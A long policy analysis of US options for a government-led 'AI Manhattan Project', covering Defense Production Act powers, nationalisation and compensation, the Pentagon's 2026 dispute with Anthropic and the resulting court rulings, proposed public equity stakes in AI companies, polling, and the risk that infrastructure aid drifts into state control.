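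Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminium to steelmakers and other manufacturers. But in August 2026 the Commerce Department used it to order American sellers of tungsten scrap and of "black mass", a material from recycled batteries, to sell all of it to US buyers for a year (Morgan Lewis, *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests*, 2026). A similar order for AI chips would rest on the same power, though it would be a far bigger step.

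The Act is a good tool for obtaining compute but a poor one for directing research, because ordering a company to invent something is harder to defend. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could argue that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein doubts that judges would read it so broadly, because the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical when officials claim vast economic powers from unclear laws.

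The Act's present funding is also too small to pay for a Manhattan-size project. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, about a tenth of what the project would cost in one year. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, but the main purposes listed in the request are chemicals, minerals and munitions. Larger Title III purchases and subsidies also need an act of Congress, unless the president waives this requirement in an emergency.

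Most of these powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. On 8 October the administration announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). This suggests that the powers were still in force, but agencies can carry out some existing commitments after a lapse. If Congress extended the Act in its September stopgap law, the extension may be short, because that law funds the government only until 11 December, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

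A project that relied on priority ratings under the Defense Production Act for its chips and transformers would depend on Congress renewing the law on time. When the Act expired in the autumn of 2025, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings, although they could arguably place orders under contracts that already had them, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains.

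Congress may also narrow the Act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031 but allow the Title I powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, so the limit is weaker than it sounds. Libertarians want to go further. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

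### Pooling chips and researchers

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government help companies pool resources voluntarily. In June 2026 Trump used it to address shortages of rocket motors, guidance systems and other weapons parts, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). An approved agreement gives companies a defence against antitrust claims, so rival AI laboratories could use one to share safety research or even chips. The provision does not expire with the rest of the Act, but its weakness is that any company can stay out.

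Forced pooling has much less legal support. Berg and Ho suggested that the government could use the Act to requisition electricity from power plants near a data centre. The original law allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The allocation power might let officials direct how a company shares out its data-centre capacity. No court has decided whether officials could use it to give most of a company's compute to a rival or a federal laboratory.

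Researchers are harder to pool than chips. The Act allows for a reserve of industry executives who volunteer to serve in government, but nothing in the law lets a president assign an OpenAI engineer to a federal laboratory. Officials would have to persuade researchers to join, and researchers might refuse if the government had just seized their employer. The project could then lose many of the people who know how to build new models, even if it had obtained the weights of every leading one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a court brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in March 2026 to support Anthropic, a direct competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon.

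### Nationalisation and its price

A president cannot take over an AI company by executive order alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman told his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law authorised the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had decided against giving presidents that power in labour disputes. In an opinion that later judges have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will.

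The Defense Production Act still contained a requisition power in 1952, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions and considered the procedure too slow. Presidents no longer have that power. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for goods meant only for the armed forces, but using it against a company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers would be hard to justify.

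Congress could authorise a takeover, as it did for fissile material in 1946, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually measure this by market value. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public, on 19 November 2026, its closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. Buying it at that price would cost as much as nearly 14 years of the Manhattan-size project. By 4 December the cost had risen to about $2.2 trillion, which would buy only one of several frontier companies.

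The true cost could differ greatly from the share price. The government would gain a business with large revenues, but it would lose much of that income if it kept the best models secret. Lawyers would also argue over the valuation date, since a rumour of nationalisation could move the price by hundreds of billions of dollars. It would cost less to take only some of a company's assets, or to use them temporarily. If the government used a company's data centres for two years, it would normally owe something like rent. If it took a copy of the model weights, it might owe compensation for a trade secret, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since 1984.

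Regulation is cheaper still, because courts rarely require compensation for rules that only lower a company's profits. This may tempt Congress to control what companies build without owning any of it, as Sanders and Casar propose.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tried several of these powers against Anthropic in early 2026, and the outcome is the best evidence of how far they extend. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under contracts that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or technically prevent a use it disliked.

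In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

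The two threats contradicted each other, as Rozenshtein and the California court later pointed out. One treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

Whether the second threat was lawful depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted only to remove the contract terms, the government could argue that it was buying the same model on different conditions, which the broad wording on allocation might allow. Anthropic could reply that it offered no customer a version without those limits, so such a version would be a new product. Rozenshtein thought the wording slightly favoured the government. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, the government's case would be much weaker. The demand would resemble the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to order. Forcing the company to retrain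 Claude might also violate the First Amendment, if the choices a company makes in training a model count as expression.

Nobody tested these arguments, because Anthropic refused on 26 February and the administration apparently dropped the idea of compulsion the next day, according to Lawfare. Trump instead told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Senators Warren and Kim had objected, in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, that Congress passed the Act to mobilise industry in emergencies. Both are senior Democrats on the committee that oversees the law, so another attempt at compulsion could affect its renewal.

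Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the administration had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority by ordering contractors to boycott Anthropic. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but had shown no real reason to fear that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. Officials had kept negotiating a contract after the sanctions began and were still discussing work with the company's newer Mythos model.

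A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a different, broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the case in detail. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to keep it from working, and the majority held that the motive does not matter. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use an old version forever.

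Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and thought the word should cover only deliberate, deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she warned, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is persuasive, because any company that updates its own model could in principle manipulate it. If the ruling stands, officials can use a security law to demand terms they could not easily obtain through the Defense Production Act.

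The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, as Lin agreed it could, but a weaker reason to compel Anthropic to sell, since rivals had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Exclusion is a flawed way to build a government-run project because the government loses the technology it wanted. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude but ended up ordering its removal within 180 days. The threat of exclusion is also less frightening to a company with many private customers. Anthropic told the court in Washington that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, yet investors valued it at $1.75 trillion less than two months after the ruling. Hegseth's wider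 boycott might have done far more damage if Lin had not struck it down.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

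## Would public stakes in AI companies amount to state control?

A 5% public stake in an AI company would give the government a share of future income but almost no say over research. The 50% stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants would come close to control. Politicians and executives discussed both in 2026, but nobody had carried out any of the plans by early December. Under most of the plans, the government would pay nothing for the shares, whereas buying Anthropic outright would cost about $2 trillion.

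### Sanders's plan for half of each company

Sanders announced his plan in the New York Times on 1 June 2026 and published the bill on 18 June. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock, paid in shares. According to Sanders's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, so Google would have to split in two.

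The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund run by a seven-member commission. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought harmed Americans.

With half the votes, the commission would fall just short of a majority, but it could block anything that needed majority approval from shareholders, such as a merger. With the support of one other small shareholder, it could choose the board. Sanders wanted 50% so that the public would have decision-making power, according to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). His 1 June plan also gave the government equal representation on each company's board, according to The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would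 Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*, but the summary of the bill mentions only voting shares, not board seats.

A half public stake comes close to nationalisation, since the state could usually get its way even though private investors owned the other half. It would not be a Manhattan Project, because none of the commission's legal duties would require anyone to be the first to build AGI. Those duties would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

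Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. Payments of that size would leave almost nothing for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support.

The source of the cash is also unclear. The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects to use dividends from the companies, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Large American technology companies typically pay out less than 1% of their value a year, far below the 5% he needs. With half the votes, the commission could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have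 less to spend on research.

Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund and everyone's payments from it would still shrink.

### Trump, OpenAI and a smaller stake

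Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a public stake to Trump in early 2025. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would invest in frontier AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could distribute the returns to households. Altman asked to meet Sanders in the week of the senator's announcement. He told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies, but could not support 50%.

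On 5 June Trump told reporters there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", and said people would like AI better as a result. Officials had already talked to AI executives about companies voluntarily handing over shares, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry expected stakes of 1% to 5%. The White House did not say how much it wanted or what it would do with the shares.

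Trump's cabinet disagreed about who should hold public stakes in AI companies. Semafor reported in June that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to use the shares for Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The choice affects control as well as money, because a federal fund could keep the shares and vote them for decades, whereas Bessent's plan would pass the wealth to millions of families. Current law limits Trump Accounts to funds that track a broad index of American shares, so the government would have to sell the AI shares first or ask Congress to change the rules.

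The most specific offer came from OpenAI, which proposed giving the government a 5% stake in the company, the Financial Times reported on 2 July. That would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. OpenAI reportedly wanted other leading companies, possibly including Anthropic, Google and Meta, to donate similar stakes to a fund modelled loosely on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* interprets the offer as a hedge against something much larger, such as Sanders's bill.

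Anthropic supports the general idea but has not publicly offered any shares. A policy paper it released in June mentions national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Dario Amodei wrote the same month that long-term income support could come from taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, or from investment accounts for everyone. According to Freifeld and Alper, an unnamed source told Reuters after the report about OpenAI that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. They also reported that the company declined to comment.

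In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, Trump said he would not nationalise the leading AI companies, but he was still undecided about taking shares in them. Asked why the government did not do so, as it had with the chipmaker Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Trump put the gain on Intel at about $60 billion.

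| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's reported offer | Trump administration's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | 50% | 5% of each leading company | Not stated |
| How the government gets it | A compulsory tax paid in shares | Companies donate it | Companies hand it over voluntarily |
| Voting rights | Full, for use against harmful decisions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who manages it | A commission of seven | A public fund, with no manager named | A wealth fund (Lutnick) or Trump Accounts (Bessent) |
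| Who receives the money | Everyone in America, plus social programmes | American households | The public, by a method not yet chosen |

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and no frontier AI company had publicly agreed to give up shares. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he released it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Trump ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but his officials dropped the broader idea later that year. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that a president cannot create such a fund by executive order.

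### What a 5% stake would give the government

If the government owned 5% of a company, it would get money only when the company paid a dividend or when the government sold its shares. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor he did not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends "for a very long time". Even if OpenAI's $42.6 billion paid out 5% a year, each American would get about $6. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the yearly payment would be about $100.

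The stake would provide even less control. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers. The directors appoint the chief executive, who decides which models to train. With 5% of the votes, the government could not elect a director under ordinary voting rules without other shareholders' support, and it would have no right to see the company's research. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights or board seat.

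The administration set a precedent for public stakes in August 2025, when the government acquired 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants that Congress had already funded. By May 2026 the shares were worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). The stake is passive. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so the stake does not let officials choose which chips Intel designs.

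Special rights could give the state control of a company, whatever the size of its stake. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received the right to appoint the whole board along with about 26% of the company, although Microsoft's stake was slightly larger and came without that right.

The government could negotiate for several kinds of influence. A board seat would give it information and one vote, although the director would legally owe loyalty to the company. A "golden share" would give it a veto over certain decisions. The administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, which lets the president block plant closures or a headquarters move but gives the government no claim on the profits. A golden share in an AI company might require federal consent before the company trained a model above a certain size, which would let officials stop research but not order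 any.

The government could direct the work only if it controlled the board or had a contract that set out what the company must build. A contract could also give it ownership of the finished model, which shareholders do not have. A 5% stake would add little to such a contract, which the government could sign without owning any shares.

A small stake could still matter as part of a company's wider relationship with the government. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them within weeks. Semafor's reporter suggested that such pressure might eventually lead companies to give up shares, and a company that donates shares while a regulator is restricting its product does so only partly voluntarily. But in that case the government's power comes from the export controls, which it could impose before it owned any shares.

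### Objections to any public stake

DeHaven's main objection is that an owner cannot be a neutral regulator. The federal government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. As a shareholder, it would lose money when its agencies acted against them. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and a finding against either would reduce the value of the public's shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow.

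The government would face this conflict even without a 5% stake. It already takes 21% of most corporate profits in tax, so it gains far more from a company's growth through tax than it would through a small shareholding. The political incentive may be stronger than the financial one, since Trump has repeatedly boasted about Intel's share price and few presidents boast about corporate tax receipts. With a 50% stake, the financial conflict would be severe, and Sanders's commission would have to weigh public safety against the solvency of companies whose dividends pay for everyone's cheque.

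Critics of the 50% plan also say that it violates property rights and would discourage investment, as The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* notes. The second objection is strong because the tax would also apply to new companies once their AI revenue reached $200 million, so anyone who invested in an AI start-up would know that they would lose half their shares if it succeeded. Investors could absorb a 5% donation much more easily, though a public company's directors would have to justify the gift. By 4 December, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $110 billion.

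DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil revenue that their governments already had a right to, while Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders replies that companies trained their models on books, songs and conversations that belong to humanity. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of payment, but it does not justify his fund, which would pay only Americans for material that people all over the world produced.

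Many companies and politicians were sceptical too. Microsoft and Meta responded coolly in June, according to Semafor, and the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis called the idea of federal stakes a "head-scratcher". The president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, also had doubts.

### Calls for nationalisation

Some writers on the left want the government to take whole companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, argues that it should do so without paying the owners. He calls this "a sovereignty question". He had made a similar case in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, where he wrote that a few billionaires control something they describe as a strategic resource, and that only the state has comparable power.

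Ackerman's argument does not depend on whether AI is as dangerous as its makers say. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and points out that outsiders cannot check such claims. He thinks private owners should not have the technology if the claims are true, and that if they are hype, the same people have inflated a bubble that threatens the economy.

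But the second possibility supports financial regulation better than it supports a takeover, because a takeover would leave the public owning businesses worth much less than advertised. Ackerman's method is also weak because the Defense Production Act, which he wants to use, no longer lets a president requisition property, and the Constitution requires compensation. He also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the "Security State", yet his plan would give that state direct control of AI.

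The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a more limited proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They would have the government take over the two companies if investors rejected them. The companies would then be cheap, and the government would be rescuing a technology that private owners could no longer afford. Investors have not rejected Anthropic, whose value has risen since it went public in November.

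David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks AI executives brought these demands on themselves. In a post on 5 June he blamed them for hyping the technology's risks without explaining its benefits, and joked that he could almost support Sanders's plan "as a stupidity tax". Ackerman's essays partly support this view, as they use Altman's comparison of AI to the development of the atomic bomb as a reason to take the industry away from him. But Sacks's complaint explains only why people find nationalisation attractive, and if the warnings are accurate, the companies were right to give them.

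Sacks's more serious worry is that a government that owned and controlled AI could use it to watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour. He opposes nationalisation for that reason, and warned that America could beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style "social credit system". The danger is much greater with a majority stake than with a 5% non-voting stake. But a government can also misuse AI without owning shares. The Pentagon was only a customer of Anthropic, with no stake in it, when it pressed the company to drop its limit on mass surveillance.

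Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced an AI evaluation bill in September 2025 that raises the possibility of nationalisation. The bill would require the energy secretary to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and Congress would decide what to do. The bill does not order a takeover or give anyone the power to carry one out. Because its stated aim is "preventing or managing" superintelligence, a takeover might be a way to stop the research.

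The bill's other powers would have a more immediate effect. Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request. Officials would learn far more about a company's research this way than by owning 5% of it.

### What polls have found

The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about Sanders's plan on 18 and 19 June 2026. The question described a bill that would make AI companies hand over half of their shares to a publicly owned fund. Half the respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 69% of them supported it. The others read that Bernie Sanders had, and 64% supported it, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The margin of error for each half is about four percentage points, so the difference could be chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from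 both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that support among Republicans was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

These figures are high for such a radical plan, but the question's wording made it easy to say yes. It omitted that a federal commission would vote the shares and that investors would receive nothing for them, and it offered no "don't know" option. Regulation was more popular than ownership in the same survey, with 81% in favor of letting the federal government block the release of a risky AI system.

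People seem warier when the government uses force. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,976 adults, taken on 25 February during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In it, 45% opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35% supported it. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, concluded from its own research that voters do not want the government "to run the industry or hand out checks". If that is right, both the control and the payments in Sanders's plan may be less popular than Verasight's headline figure suggests.

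The Washington Times (2025) reported that an older survey, taken when the government acquired its Intel shares in August 2025, found that 62% favoured federal stakes in national security companies that receive taxpayer support. This result may not apply to frontier AI companies, which raise most of their money from private investors. None of these questions covered whether the government should take over an AI company or direct its research.

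## Does the label confuse building infrastructure with taking over research?

The phrase "AI Manhattan Project" can hide a real disagreement, because people use it for infrastructure programmes as well as for government-run projects. Most speakers make their meaning clear once they describe a policy. The USCC did not, and its 2024 recommendation is the best example of the confusion. The case against the label runs as follows:

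1. Politicians and commentators use one phrase for infrastructure programmes and for government-run projects.
2. The two need different laws, budgets and safeguards.
3. A person can therefore support one and oppose the other.
4. So people who agree that the country needs an AI Manhattan Project may disagree about what the government should do.

The first premise is easy to confirm, and people used the phrase loosely long before 2023. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay from before the release of ChatGPT, Martin and Halina noted that people already applied it to DeepMind's private effort to build AGI as well as to military efforts. More recently, the Department of Energy posted a slogan that names no policy: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*).

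The second premise holds for the clear cases. An infrastructure programme needs money from Congress, permits and leases on federal land. A government-run project needs contracts that give the government the finished model or, if the companies refuse, a new law and compensation. The Department of Energy has announced about $600 million for the Genesis Mission, while a project that took the same share of the economy as the original Manhattan Project would cost about $128 billion a year. The safeguards for an infrastructure programme are mainly rules on who pays for the electricity and which companies benefit. A government-run project would also need rules on who may use the model, who can stop its training and how Congress oversees secret work.

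The conclusion is only that the phrase *may* hide a disagreement. There is some evidence, though thinner, that it has misled people. Kuiken wanted the government to have AGI, while Helberg's example was faster permits for data centres. *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, a Digital Watch news summary, reported the AGI race and the permits together without noting that the permits did not require an AGI programme. A critique in China-US Focus described Genesis as an attempt to control "the entire trajectory of AI discovery" through a central platform. The Genesis order gives officials no such power, but its comparison with the Manhattan Project may have encouraged that reading.

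### Who makes the argument

Most critics make only part of this argument, and they disagree about what the label hides. Zhang's South China Morning Post column, *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, argues that the label exaggerates the government's power. The state owned the programme in 1942, Zhang writes, but Washington now waits in line "like a customer" for technology it neither controls nor understands.

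CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* makes nearly the opposite complaint. It describes Genesis as "industrial policy with national security branding," in which the government chooses partner companies, gives them access to federal data, and works out afterwards who owns the inventions. Both criticisms could be right, since a government can decide which companies benefit from public resources without deciding what those companies build.

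The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that the industry's supporters make restraining these companies look unpatriotic by comparing data centre construction to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. This explains why a company might like the label even if it would hate to work under military control, since it gets the prestige of a wartime project and keeps its own research plans.

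Aschenbrenner draws the same distinction, but uses it to criticise infrastructure plans. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls well-meant plans for licensing, safety standards and a public cloud with "a few hundred million in compute for academics" a "category error". He thinks superintelligence will be a military technology, so a grant programme is the wrong kind of response. One can reject his forecast and still accept that paying for academics' computing and commanding a national weapons project are different kinds of policy.

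### Scoring the proposals

The table compares the main proposals with the five features of the original project. "Not stated" means the proposal leaves the matter open, so a later law or contract could settle it either way.

| Proposal | Public spending | Priority for scarce goods | Central direction of research | Secrecy | State ownership of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC recommendation | Yes, no amount given | Yes, a DX rating | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though "acquiring" AGI suggests it |
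| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Yes, trillions of dollars | Partly: "every GPU we can find" | Yes | Yes, at a secure site | Partly: military uses |
| Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" | Little, as most money is private | Partly: federal land and faster permits | No | Not stated | No |
| Genesis Mission order | Partly: existing funds only | Not stated | Partly: officials choose the problems | Partly: vetting and classification rules | Left to later policies |
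| Slotkin's speech | Yes, no amount given | Not stated | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sanders's 50% stake | No, companies hand over shares | Not stated | Partly: votes can block decisions | Not stated | Partly: half of each company |
| OpenAI's reported 5% offer | No, companies donate shares | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Slightly: 5% of each company |

Only Aschenbrenner's forecast has all five features in some form, and it is a prediction by a private citizen. Even he expects the state to reserve for itself only the military uses of superintelligence. He compares the arrangement to Boeing, which built bombers with the armed forces and then used the technology in the passenger jets it sold.

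The USCC's recommendation is the most ambiguous of the seven. It asked for the two features that an infrastructure programme can have but left open the three that would show whether the state was to run the research. Wright and Slotkin belong to different parties, but on this question they are closer to each other than to Aschenbrenner. Sanders's stake is a different kind of policy, and people seldom call it a Manhattan Project.

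### The CREATE AI Act

Congress is considering an infrastructure programme that hardly anyone calls a Manhattan Project. The CREATE AI Act would make permanent the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, datasets and software they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot since January 2024. The pilot has supported more than 600 projects across all 50 states, according to *One rare bipartisan AI bill is moving through Congress* (Björkman and Brewer, 2026), an opinion piece by two lobbyists for the technology company Cognizant.

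The NAIRR pilot began under an executive order from Joe Biden. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the pilot continued and his AI Action Plan endorsed it. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* describes it as "shared national infrastructure". A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That averages about $430 million a year, or about a third of 1% of the annual cost of a Manhattan-size project.

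Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker introduced the Senate version, the *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), on 29 April 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Don Beyer introduced the House version in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026, the last action listed in LegiScan's record of the *CREATE AI Act of 2025*. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

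The lobbyists Björkman and Brewer argue that the Act "does not pick winners" and complements private research. Cognizant expects to benefit from the results, but the claim is plausible, because the government would supply machines for researchers to use on their own questions. Björkman and Brewer also cite the race with China as a reason to pass the Act, but they don't mention the Manhattan Project.

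Legislators can also separate the two kinds of policy within a single bill. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, puts the research resource in a part on research and development and its rules for frontier AI under a separate title. A member of Congress can support the computing and object to the rules, or the reverse, much more easily with this draft than with a slogan.

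### Can help with land and power turn into control?

Aid often comes with conditions, which can give officials influence over a company they do not own. If this influence reaches far enough into research, an infrastructure programme could gradually become a government-run project, and the second premise is too simple.

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 analysis from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts that government control over AI companies will increase gradually through separate policies, a process it calls "soft nationalization." Officials worried about a threat to national security would adopt one measure to deal with it, then add another if the threat grew. The analysis lists thirteen groups of measures, including monitoring a company's work, vetting its staff, restricting its customers, allocating its computing power and buying its shares. A full takeover would be a last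 resort, partly because AI research is closely tied to the other businesses of large companies such as Google and Microsoft.

Leasing federal land to AI companies might gradually give the government some control over their research. Suppose a company builds a data centre costing billions of dollars on a Department of Energy site, under a lease with security rules. The company cannot move the building, so officials can ask for more when the lease comes up for renewal. They might want to vet the engineers, then inspect the models, and then approve each large training run. The state would then be directing research to some extent, although Congress had voted only to provide land and power.

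Actual conditions have not gone that far. Biden's clean-power condition for federal sites lasted only months. The White House's Genesis order goes further on security. It requires outside partners to follow rules on classified information, exports and cybersecurity, and the energy secretary to set up the "highest standards of vetting" for anyone who uses the platform. A company that wants the government's scientific data may therefore have to change who works on a project and where. But these rules cover only work done with the platform, so a company that dislikes them can train its commercial models elsewhere.

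The government's firmest control so far came through a power over exports that it already had. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Read literally, the order might have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. But because it did not come through infrastructure aid, it is weak evidence that such aid leads to control.

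The term "soft nationalisation" can be as vague as "Manhattan Project". Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and reliance on government contracts, and concludes that nationalisation "has already begun". The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* calls both equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalisation and rejects them along with outright ownership. Definitions this broad would cover both a subsidised chip factory and a federal veto over training runs, although only the veto would let officials stop research.

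The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests more useful questions: who has custody of a frontier system, who may release it, who may use it, and who makes the final decision about it. Lutnick's directive temporarily decided who could use two models, while Anthropic kept custody of them. A legislator could ask the same questions about a power subsidy before voting for it.

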